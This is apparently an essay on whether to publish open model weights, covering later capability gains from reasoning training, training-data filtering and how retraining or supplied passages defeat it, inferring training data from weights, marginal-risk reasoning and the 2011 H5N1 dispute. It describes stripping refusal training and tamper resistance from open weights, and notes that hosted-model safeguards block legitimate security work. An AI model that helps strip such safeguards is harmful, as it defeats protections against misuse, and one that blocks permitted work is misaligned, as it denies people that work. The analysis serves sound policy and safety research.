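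Training a model to comply shows what it can already do, while training it on the dangerous task shows what a determined user could make it do. Thinking Machines describes its study as a search for worst-case capability, but retraining for compliance alone probably underestimates it. OpenAI's test was stricter, though it too covered only the methods its staff knew and had the resources to use in 2025. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported a test of this kind before release. By then people were downloading the larger version of gpt-oss more than three million times a month.

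### Learning or postponement

Developers can act on problems found while they still host a model. OpenAI withdrew a model from its own staff after a trial revealed failures that its tests had missed, and it reversed an update to GPT-4o after outsiders found faults.

There is much less evidence for the last step, from a hosted model to open weights. GPT-2 went through every planned stage regardless of what the research found, and the decisions on Inkling and gpt-oss were based on tests before release, not on months of observing a growing group of users. Their developers would also have learned little about later inference from a hosted trial, because it shows only what people attempt with current methods while they are being observed. In the two-period model, partial tests made waiting worthwhile only if they caught more than two thirds of real dangers. Nobody knows whether any series of stages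 would catch that many for open weights.

Project Glasswing illustrates another way delay can help. Suppose the holder in the two-period model learns nothing by waiting, but others use the time to prepare, which reduces the possible harm from 60 to 20. Publishing in the second period is then worth 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 4, compared with 2 for publishing at once. Delay is worthwhile as long as preparation brings the harm below about 27. The value of this kind of delay depends on how many flaws people repair in time, rather than how many the model finds.

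Thinking Machines says that a developer should widen access only when the evidence supports it. It doesn't specify what evidence would justify the next stage, how much uncertainty is acceptable, what should stop the process or how to measure whether society is ready. It promises a more detailed framework later. Until a developer answers these questions, it can treat almost any result as a reason to continue, as OpenAI did in 2019. A developer could commit before the first stage to a rule such as keeping the weights closed until maintainers have dealt with half of the serious flaws reported to them. Such a rule would be crude, and the right share is debatable, but outsiders could tell whether the developer had followed it.

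## What later methods extract from published model weights

Published model weights don't change, but people keep finding ways to get more out of them, such as training the model further, letting it reason longer before it answers, or building better software around it. In September 2024 the Chinese company Alibaba published the weights of Qwen2.5-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters. The version Alibaba had tuned to follow instructions solved 8 of the 30 problems in the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. By the end of January 2025, two groups of researchers had trained Qwen2.5-32B to solve between half and three quarters of the same problems.

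### Two ways to improve an old model

One of the groups worked at DeepSeek, another Chinese AI company. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company trained R1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek generated reasoning for hundreds of thousands of questions, mostly in mathematics and programming, and kept only the solutions that reached the right answer. It added about 200,000 examples of ordinary tasks such as writing and translation, then trained six existing open-weight models to imitate the combined 800,000. Four of the models were Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, and the other two were Llama models that Meta had published in July and December 2024.

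The smallest of the six, with 1.5 billion parameters, then solved 28.9% of the AIME problems, while GPT-4o, a far larger model that OpenAI hosted, solved 9.3%. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model from July reached 50.4%, and the 70-billion-parameter one from December reached 70.0%.

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked how little training would be enough. They collected 59,029 questions, had Google's Gemini write out its reasoning for each, and chose 1,000 that were difficult, varied and well formatted. Training Qwen2.5-32B on these took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

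They then made the trained model reason for longer. Whenever it was about to output the marker that ends its reasoning, their software blocked the marker and added the word "Wait". In one example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry", but after the "Wait" it reread the word and counted three.

| Version of Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 (easier contest problems) | GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) |
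|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's tuned version | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| s1, trained on 1,000 examples | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| s1 with longer reasoning | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| Trained by DeepSeek on 800,000 examples | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |

The AIME has only 30 problems, so the gain from longer reasoning was just two more correct answers. The score stopped rising after six "Waits", and blocking the marker too often can send the model into repetitive loops.

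The final training run for s1 used 7 GPU-hours. At $2 an hour, the price DeepSeek assumes for its own chips, that costs $14, not counting Gemini's answers or the experiments that led to the recipe. Muennighoff and colleagues also trained on all 59,000 examples, which took 394 GPU-hours. At the same rate, training on DeepSeek's 800,000 examples would take about 5,400 GPU-hours and cost $11,000.

R1 itself cost more, with DeepSeek spending $294,000 to develop it from a base model it already had. But DeepSeek then published the weights, so others could use R1 as a teacher without paying for that work. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes s1.1, a follow-up in which Muennighoff and colleagues replaced Gemini's reasoning with R1's. They report that s1.1 is better than the original. DeepSeek's release increased what people could get out of weights that Alibaba had published months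 earlier.

### What was already in the weights

Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5-32B could already reason because its original training included a great deal of reasoning, and that their 1,000 examples only activated the ability. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) takes the same view of s1 and calls the ability "latent in pretrained weights". The best evidence is that only 53.6% of the 1,000 solutions were correct. A model can hardly learn much new mathematics from examples that are wrong almost half the time, but it can learn from them to check its work and try another approach.

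A latent ability may still be hard to bring out. When the researchers picked 1,000 examples at random, the model scored 36.7% on the AIME, and when they picked for variety alone it scored 26.7%, no better than Alibaba's version. Much of the difficulty was in finding the right examples, which the researchers published.

DeepSeek also trained Qwen2.5-32B by reinforcement learning, without a teacher's solutions. The model attempted problems repeatedly, and the training reinforced whatever had led to correct answers. This method can only strengthen approaches that the model sometimes produces by itself, and it raised the AIME score to 47.0%. Training on R1's solutions raised it to 72.6%. The 25.6-point difference is a rough measure of how much the teacher added, though longer reinforcement learning might have narrowed it.

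Qwen2.5 might have learned to reason from the output of newer models on the web. To rule this out, DeepSeek repeated the experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had published in August 2024, a month before OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model. Reinforcement learning brought it to 22.3% on the AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's tuned version. On the 2025 contest, whose problems did not exist when the weights were published, it scored 18.1%, compared with 4.6% for the tuned version. However, DeepSeek's early attempts with two other small models produced no meaningful gain, so how much latent ability a model has seems to depend on its size and original training.

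Later methods improve a model's reasoning more than its factual recall, because a model cannot reason its way to an obscure fact it never learned. DeepSeek built both R1 and an ordinary chat model, V3, from the same base weights. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, a mathematics competition, and V3 scored 39.2%. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, R1 scored 30.1% and V3 scored 24.9%. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested 14 reasoning models and reached the conclusion in its title. Models built from old weights may therefore become able to do dangerous tasks that mostly take skill, such as finding flaws in software, sooner than tasks that require rare knowledge, unless somebody supplies that knowledge.

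### Better software around the same weights

A model can also perform better without any change to its weights. Agent software, which researchers call a harness or scaffold, lets a model search files, run programs and react to the results. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33.6% of tasks that involved repairing real programs with one scaffold and 53.6% with another. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) lists a gain of 14 to 16 points for Grok 4 when its developer, xAI, used its own scaffold instead of a public one. These are hosted models, but anyone who has downloaded a model can change the software around it in the same way.

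The choice of scaffold appears to affect scores less for recent models. DeepSeek tested one of its newest models on command-line tasks with eight scaffolds, and its scores ranged from 84.1% to 90.6% (*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, 2026). *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three open-weight models, including Inkling, with three scaffolds each and found that the choice of scaffold mainly affected cost. Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens (words or parts of words) per solved task with one scaffold and 1.3 million with another. Halving the cost lets an attacker with a fixed budget attempt twice as many targets.

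An unsuitable scaffold can hide what a model can do. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) tested a 32-billion-parameter model on writing missing parts of a program. The model scored 39.6 as an agent limited to ten steps, 63.5 when allowed 75 steps, and 66.6 without agent software.

Some reported differences between scaffolds are partly noise. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that changing the scaffold altered GPT-4o's result by up to 4 tasks out of 15, but chance alone could account for about 2. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends testing a model with several scaffolds. The best result matters more than the average for a release decision, because an attacker will use whichever scaffold works.

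### How large a safety margin should be

A test before release measures what a model can do with the methods the testers have. Suppose Alibaba had decided in September 2024 to withhold any model that could solve half of the AIME. Qwen2.5-32B would have scored well below that limit, but with the methods available four months later it would have exceeded it. Better testing might not have helped, because OpenAI had only just released o1 and had not published its method. The retraining tests on gpt-oss and Inkling also covered only the methods available at the time.

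A developer can allow for this by requiring a score well below the one it considers dangerous. One way to estimate the margin is to look at how much later methods improved earlier models. A gain of 20 points means something different at 5% than at 75%, so it helps to work with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

later odds = k × odds at release

If the danger begins at a score of 50%, where the odds are 1, the odds at release must be below 1/k, or a score below 1/(1 + k). The table gives k, calculated from V3 and R1.

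| Test | V3 | R1 | k | Highest acceptable score at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2% | 79.8% | 6.1 | 14.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | 59.1% | 71.5% | 1.7 | 36.5% |
| SimpleQA | 24.9% | 30.1% | 1.3 | 43.5% |

For Qwen2.5-32B, the improvement on the AIME from 26.7% to 72.6% gives a k of 7.3. A developer worried about a skill such as hacking would therefore need a much larger margin than one worried about recall of facts. But these figures come from a single advance in methods and from tasks whose answers a computer can check, which suit reinforcement learning especially well. Nobody knows whether k would be similar for planning a crime.

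A developer could better estimate the probability of harm used in the two-period model by applying the newest methods to many old models that tested below a danger threshold at release, and counting how many now cross it. In the two-period model, waiting was the better choice when this probability was above 0.2. Even if none of ten old models crossed the threshold, the true rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. The developer would need 14 old models with no crossings to bring that limit below 20%.

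That calculation treats the models as independent, but a new method such as reasoning training improves many models at once, so 14 models may amount to only one or two independent tests. The count also covers only the years since the models came out, while published weights remain available indefinitely. On the other hand, old weights add little danger once stronger open models exist, so a margin may have to hold only until then.

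### Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A developer that cannot predict later extraction methods might instead try to publish weights that contain nothing dangerous to extract. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is not enough, because anyone with the weights can undo that training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed dangerous material from the data before training. They used harmless biology questions as a stand-in for knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon.

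Their filter first searched each document for terms from a list. In the stricter version, they removed every document with at least two of these terms, which was about 8% of the main training data. In the milder version, a small language model checked the flagged documents in part of the data, and they restored those it classified as harmless. They then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models trained on filtered data did much worse on the biology questions than one trained on unfiltered data, but about as well on other subjects.

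The researchers also tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, over ten times as much as models with earlier safeguards had withstood. This training took only 17 hours on two chips, and O'Brien and colleagues admit that a few thousand more steps would cost an attacker very little. They expect good training text to be harder to find, since the collection of texts and questions they used had cost more than $200,000 to make, though AI may well make such collections cheaper too.

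An attacker may not need to retrain the model. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included a passage with the answer, so a user could supply the missing knowledge from a document or a web search. Adding a safeguard that disrupts the model's processing of dangerous topics made this much harder, but none of the defences withstood an attack that combined retraining with supplied passages.

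O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the right passage could read it without a model's help. This is reassuring about simple facts, but less so if the model can explain a text the reader would not otherwise understand. Later methods tend to improve that kind of reasoning. For a hosted model, the same weakness can be useful, because the provider can filter the knowledge out and give it back only to vetted users, through a database that the model consults.

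In October 2026, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues cast doubt on the resistance to retraining. Their paper, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, proved that a model lacking some information will not necessarily be slow to learn it. A toy model shows why. Its output is a × b × x, and the right answer is x. If a = 0, the output is always 0 whether b is 1 or 0, so neither version reveals anything about the answer. But each training step changes a in proportion to b, and b in proportion to a. The version with b = 1 can learn the right answer in one step, while the version with b = 0 never learns anything.

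Large models also have many sets of weights that give the same answers but learn at different speeds. Rosati and colleagues rewrote the weights of two of the *Deep Ignorance* models into other such sets, which takes little compute and no new data, and then trained each version for 293 steps.

| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as published | 68.9% | 60.0% |
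| Filtered, as published | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rosati and colleagues accept that filtering can be useful but conclude that it may provide little or no resistance to retraining. That conclusion goes further than their experiment, which was short and used only three runs per version. On new questions, the rewritten filtered model still scored six points below the unfiltered one, though a gap of that size could be chance. Their proof matters more for a permanent release, because it means that a developer cannot infer how long retraining will take from the fact that information was removed. A guarantee would have to hold for the fastest attack available to anyone with the weights, and O'Brien and colleagues had already said that tests like theirs cannot establish the worst case.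 Developers of AI models for biology, some of whom also filter their training data, face the same difficulty.

### What weights reveal about their training data

Many developers publish a model's weights but not its training data. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, tested how much the weights reveal about the texts used for fine-tuning. Their method needs the weights from before and after fine-tuning. Both are often public, because many developers start from somebody else's open model.

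The difference between the two sets of weights shows the direction in which the fine-tuning moved the model. For any public text x, an attacker can calculate the change u(x) that training on it would make to the original weights, and score the text by how well the two directions agree:

score(x) = u(x) · (final weights − original weights)

The researchers built up a set one text at a time, so that the combined change pointed in the right direction. Just taking the texts with the highest scores works badly, because those texts tend to resemble one another. The researchers then used the fine-tuned model to label the texts, trained a fresh copy of the original model on the chosen set, and compared it with the published one.

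| Task | Trained on random texts | Trained on chosen texts | Published model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting news into 4 topics | 66% | 80% | 88% |
| Sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 classes | 40% | 60% | 88% |
| Telling good film reviews from bad | 55% | 64% | 81% |

The chosen texts were 1,000 Wikipedia passages, none from the real training data. A model trained on them closed nearly two thirds of the gap between one trained on random texts and the published model for news, but only a third for film reviews. In a test on ordinary web text, the method lowered a Llama model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, from 3.3 to 2.3, compared with 2.0 for the published model.

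Morris and colleagues recovered a substitute for the training data, not the data itself. By their measure of similarity in meaning, the texts they chose were hardly closer to the real training texts than random texts were. A company that keeps its data secret to stop others from copying its model would therefore have more reason to worry than the people whose words are in the data.

This changes if the attacker can search a collection that includes the real texts. Morris and colleagues mixed the real texts into the public collection and found that the method chose texts closer to the real data as their share of the collection grew. They think an attacker may be able to locate real training texts this way. A hospital that fine-tunes an open model on patients' letters and publishes the weights would therefore have to consider that, if a larger collection of letters leaks later, the weights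 could help someone work out which of them it had used.

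## Arguments for and against open model weights

No developer can test a model against every later method, but each still has to decide whether to publish the weights. The case for withholding them has four premises:

- The developer cannot undo the release.
- Later methods may make the weights more dangerous.
- Delay will teach someone something useful.
- This developer's restraint changes what other people can get.

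If tests already show that a model is dangerous, the developer has reason to withhold it regardless of what later methods or delay might bring. For other models, all four premises matter, and each could be false.

### Where the premises can fail

Few people dispute that published weights are permanent, but supporters of release can reasonably argue that the weights need not do permanent harm, because people other than the developer can block misuse. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), an essay in favour of open models, lists banks that stop payments, security firms that repair flaws and suppliers that control the ingredients of weapons. Once everyone has installed a repair, attacks on the old flaw stop working, even if the model that found the flaw is still available. But such defences take time, and the developer can do little to help. A company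 that hosts a faulty model can correct it for all users at once, as Bengio and colleagues note, but people who have downloaded the model can keep using the faulty version.

Later methods can improve old weights, as reasoning training did for Qwen2.5-32B. An August 2025 essay in AI Frontiers objects that the link between capability and real harm is uncertain, and would restrict open models only on evidence that reaches a minimum level of confidence. It argued that even the best models gave criminals only a negligible advantage, which is much harder to argue now. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the fixes, at a cost of about $1,000 per attack.

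Evidence of this kind often comes after the weights are public, so a rule that depends on it can restrict later models but not the one already released. Tests before release cannot fully replace this evidence. Zhang quotes the AI researcher David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". For the same reason, a rule requiring proof of safety would end open releases.

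Developers may also learn nothing from a delay that changes their decision, as seems to have happened with GPT-2. But a developer of open models can learn from other companies' hosted models. According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), when the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, Anthropic's hosted Claude Fable 5.1 had been at the same level for 64 days. Anthropic had therefore had two months to see how people used and misused a model of that strength, but Moonshot could learn only what Anthropic and its users chose to share.

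Withholding a model's weights achieves little if someone else publishes an equivalent model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives an example. In 2025, Anthropic warned that its hosted model Claude Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek published the weights of an updated R1 that did even better on general benchmarks. A later index from Epoch AI scores the two about equally, with Opus 4 at 143 and R1 at 142. Neither comparison shows that R1 was as good at the dangerous tasks, so Anthropic's caution may have achieved more than the example suggests.

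How much a developer achieves by withholding a model's weights depends on whether a stronger open model is already available. Amazon published its model Ergo on 1 December 2026, when the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro had been available for almost a month. Unless Ergo is unusually good at something dangerous, withholding it would have changed little. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open model, so withholding it would have left only weaker models to download, at least until a rival caught up.

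### Marginal risk

Comparisons like these measure marginal risk. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues developed this idea for open models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They had noticed that people drew opposite conclusions from the same facts. For example, a language model can give accurate information about dangerous viruses, but so can Wikipedia.

Their method has six steps. An analyst first describes the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources, then the existing risk and the existing defences. Next come the evidence of what open models add and how easily society could defend itself against the addition. The last step is to state the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. They then applied the method to two threats themselves:

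| | Finding software flaws to attack | Making fake sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| Existing risk | Attackers had long used automated tools | People already used photo editors and simpler AI tools |
| Existing defences | Defenders used the same tools and paid for reports of flaws | Websites could remove images, but the tools had spread widely |
| What open models added | No known successful misuse | Models tuned to depict a particular person, which non-experts could use |
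| Ease of further defence | AI could help defenders too | Hard, because many models ran on a phone or laptop |
| Marginal risk in 2024 | Low | Considerable |

Kapoor and colleagues gave software flaws a low rating because they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models would not greatly favour attackers. The attacks on Firefox put that assumption in doubt. Because they stated it, readers can see which part of their analysis needs revision.

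They also acknowledged that their framework does not weigh benefits against risks, consider what is lost by not releasing a model, or cover "unknown unknowns". The last omission is serious when a release is permanent, because later training improves some models much more than others, and two models that perform equally well today may not do so after it.

A comparison with an existing open model is soundest when that model is as easy to obtain and run as the one being assessed, and performs about as well at the dangerous task after testers have retrained both models for it. A hosted model is a poorer baseline because its provider can monitor users and cut them off, although Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that such safeguards work. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends using marginal risk to assess harms that already exist, such as cyberattacks, but not new ones,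 such as an AI system escaping human control. It also recommends stating the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

A model identical to an existing one can still add risk if it reaches new people. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, gives the example of harmful medical advice, which is likely to increase with the number of users.

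### When small steps add up

A series of releases can greatly increase total risk even if each adds little. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss in 2025, the larger version scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model on practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Other open models did about as well, so the marginal risk looked small. But Zhang notes that the best models were by then within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. The increase in risk was much larger compared with a world without such models.

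*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects comparing a new model's risk with that of the developer's own previous open model, calling such comparisons a "slippery slope", because small increases in risk can compound. Suppose that open models create a 1% yearly chance of a disaster and that each new release multiplies this chance by 1.1. The first release adds only a tenth of a percentage point, which a developer could call negligible, but after 24 releases the chance is almost 10% a year.

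Estimates of marginal risk therefore depend heavily on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a fixed baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the most dangerous models now available, and finds that AI companies are inconsistent about which they use. A moving baseline can hide growth in total risk, a problem that *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) compares to the frog in slowly heating water. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Google DeepMind's safety policy explicitly allowed it to justify a deployment by the added risk relative to competitors.

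Society could instead limit the total risk. If it tolerated no more than a 3% yearly chance of disaster in the example, the eleventh release would be the last. But refusing the twelfth would prevent only 0.3 percentage points of additional risk, and its developer could fairly complain of being restricted because of everyone else's releases. The moving baseline is the right way to measure what a single refusal would prevent, while the fixed baseline shows when governments need stronger defences or a limit that binds everyone. A company that uses only the moving baseline can act reasonably at every step and still help create a danger that nobody would have accepted at the start.

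A developer's marginal risk can be small because the total risk is large. If three developers each have an independent 80% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 99.2%. If one developer stops, the chance falls only to 96%, so each can truthfully say that its withdrawal would make little difference. A similar example appears in the discussion under *marginal risk is bs*, a LessWrong post. The post objects to companies using marginal risk to excuse otherwise unacceptable risks. The example supports that objection, but it also shows that restraint by one company would not be enough.

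### What open weights make possible

Some safety research is impossible without a model's weights. Researchers who study how a model works internally need to see and change its parameters, and those repeating an experiment need a copy that the developer can't withdraw before they finish. Rosati and colleagues could expose a weakness in models trained on filtered data because O'Brien and colleagues had published the weights. Outside researchers may also find dangers that the developer missed or chose not to disclose. Some research requires the training data as well as the weights, such as testing whether a model has amplified a bias in that data.

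Defenders can run an open model on their own computers, adapt it to their systems and use it without asking a competitor or a foreign company for permission. This helps because safeguards on hosted models often block legitimate security work. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, called this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Both may be right, since a software company with its own security team can use a new model at once, while a hospital has to wait for its suppliers.

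With open weights, a clinic can also process patients' records without sending them to an AI company, and a user with no internet connection can run a small model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava leaves on their phones, and a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language under terms that leave the recordings with the communities. These are good arguments for open models in general, but they have little bearing on whether to release the most powerful ones, since a model small enough for a phone is unlikely to be among the most dangerous.

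The argument that open weights spread power does apply to the most powerful models. If only a few companies control them, those companies decide what everyone else's AI may do and what it costs. AI Frontiers calls this "digital feudalism". Open weights let others set their own rules and compete. By August 2025, developers had shared more than 160,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. Kapoor and colleagues caution that open weights are unlikely to make the market for AI chips less concentrated. Open weights may also leave users dependent on the few companies rich enough to train a leading model and give it away.

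An open model keeps working even if its developer goes bankrupt, raises prices or loses a government's approval. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, lists this stability as a benefit, although the institute also warns of irreversible misuse. Users of the two hosted models that Anthropic switched off in June 2026 did not have this protection. A hospital or a foreign government may reasonably refuse to depend on a service that its provider can switch off.

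Withholding can also have permanent effects, so it is wrong to argue that only release is irreversible and that caution therefore carries no risk. A company that goes without close competitors for long enough may gain customers, data and political influence that later competition cannot undo, and delayed research can come too late for some of the people it would have helped. In the two-period model, waiting has an advantage of 5, so such a loss would have to exceed 5 to make release the better choice. Nobody can reliably quantify the harm from entrenched power.

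AI Frontiers concludes that developers should be free to publish even the most advanced models unless the risk is unacceptable and no other, less burdensome measure can reduce it. It would accept a requirement for outside tests and a documented decision before release. This is a reasonable default for most models, but for the most advanced ones it gives too little weight to timing, because a government can later lift a restriction that proves unnecessary but cannot recall a dangerous model once its weights are published.

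### The gap between open and closed models in late 2026

The disadvantage of keeping open models behind the frontier depends on how far behind they are. On 3 December 2026, Raschka compared models on an index of general ability and checked when a publicly available closed model had first reached each open model's score. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, scored 337, which a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. Ergo, the best open model from the United States, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

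The gap between open and closed models appears to be larger in hacking ability. AISI tested open models on 70 short tasks and on simulated attacks on whole networks. GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on the short tasks, but was nearly seven months behind on the simulated attacks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI, also judged it significantly weaker than the best American closed models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a similar gap for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3.

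| Date | Source | Ability measured | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Mozilla | Length of tasks a model can complete | 4.4 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | General | 3 months |

These figures may understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. *how far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, estimates that the gap looks almost half as large on public benchmarks as on private ones, and companies may have stronger models that they have not released. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly overstated their lag.

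AISI describes the gap of three to seven months as time for defenders to prepare. That is enough for a company to repair its own software if it moves quickly, but volunteers could need years to clear the backlog from Project Glasswing at the recent rate. An attacker also needs little money once the weights are released. One long attempt at AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, but $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the weaker DeepSeek V4-Pro.

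A short gap also means that one developer can delay public access only briefly by keeping its weights closed. If Moonshot had kept Kimi K3.1 Pro closed and its nearest open rival were three months behind, the public would have had to wait about three months for comparable weights. The delay helps if defenders use the time, but it gives little protection against methods that nobody will invent for years.

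When one developer withholds its model weights, users lose little as long as other developers keep publishing, because they can usually download a model nearly as good within a few months. If all developers withheld their best models, defenders would gain much more time, but research, competition and independence would suffer more. An argument for one company withholding its weights therefore does not by itself justify the same policy for all developers.

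### Rules that depend on the model

Several proposals would apply different rules to different models. Özcan and colleagues would make openness depend on demonstrated safety. Most models could remain open, but if a model exceeded a danger threshold and still had clear scientific value, only verified researchers could download it. Others could use it in a secure environment without receiving the weights. AI safety institutes in different countries would develop common tests and thresholds.

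Verified downloads are the weakest part of this plan. Özcan and colleagues cite UK Biobank as an example to follow, but approved researchers repeatedly exposed its data. Meta limited its first LLaMA model to approved users in 2023, and the weights soon became available to everyone. One leak can make a restricted release public, so secure environments are much safer for models above the threshold. However, these environments cost more and leave the host in charge, so they are a poor answer to worries about concentrated power.

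Bengio and colleagues lay out options without choosing a policy. They want developers to test what a model can do after someone has retrained it for harm, and they suggest giving auditors full access and widening access gradually before the weights are public. They also warn that small increases in marginal risk can add up, so a tier based only on comparison with existing models would not address their concern.

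Some developers of open models accept that they need a wider safety margin. In the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, and the Chinese organisation Concordia AI argue that developers who plan to publish a model's weights should take precautions when tests show a lower level of capability than would otherwise require them. This applies only to models near the frontier in a dangerous skill, which exempts small projects such as the cassava tool.

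There is no common standard yet for assigning models to tiers. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with the models then available, a test that Özcan and colleagues call "a moving target" in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba had published models of similar ability without comparable tests. Mozilla reports that in 2026 the US government considered banning open models and decided against it. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of some closed models, but according to The Next Web it does not yet cover open ones, even though developers cannot withdraw those after release.

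## Dual-use biology, from the 2011 influenza papers to data for AI models

Governments had to decide how to handle dangerous biological findings long before anyone worried about model weights. In 2011, two teams of virologists submitted papers on bird flu to leading journals. Over the following months, officials and scientists considered publishing the papers without the details, giving the details only to vetted researchers, and publishing the papers in full.

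### The H5N1 dispute

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people but by 2011 had killed about 60% of those with confirmed infections. It did not spread easily from person to person, and nobody knew whether it could evolve to do so. Ron Fouchier, at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, at the University of Wisconsin, each led US-funded experiments that produced modified viruses able to spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

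The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent expert committee, for advice. The National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints the official statements that followed. In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. It judged the possible harm to be of "unusually high magnitude" and called its advice unprecedented in the life sciences. *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, by Butler and Ledford, reports that the board also feared full publication would draw more laboratories into the work and make an accidental release more likely.

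The advice was not binding. CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* reported that Fouchier's team had "grudgingly agreed" to revise its paper. The US government said it was setting up a secure way to give the details to people who legitimately needed them. In January 2012 flu researchers paused this kind of experiment for 60 days, and the journals held the papers back.

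In February the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva to examine the plan for vetted access, including the researchers and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. They read the full and redacted papers under tight security and agreed that redaction was not viable. Nobody had decided who should qualify for the details, which organisation would choose or how to keep the details confidential among flu laboratories worldwide. Differences in national law would have made a quick solution even harder.

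More time might have solved those problems, and the participants thought that a future case might need such a system. But they pointed out that the experiments had used well-known techniques, so a knowledgeable scientist could work out what the journals had removed, which no access system can prevent. Fouchier had also described his work at a conference in Malta in September 2011, before the board gave its advice. And since two teams had reached the same general result, withholding one paper would have done little unless the other team also withheld theirs, which is how the unilateralist's curse arises.

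The WHO group preferred full publication, after a safety review and an effort to explain the work to the public. On 29 and 30 March the US board met again to consider revised papers, explanations from the researchers, unpublished data on the virus in nature and a classified briefing. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and a vote of 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. The two sides disagreed about the risks and benefits of Fouchier's paper:

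| Question | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Would the paper soon help someone cause harm? | No, because the modified viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air | Yes, because they appeared to be as lethal as the original strain |
| Would it help to protect the public? | It might improve the monitoring of viruses and the choice of vaccines | Probably not much in the near term, because viruses in nature may evolve differently and monitoring was too slow |
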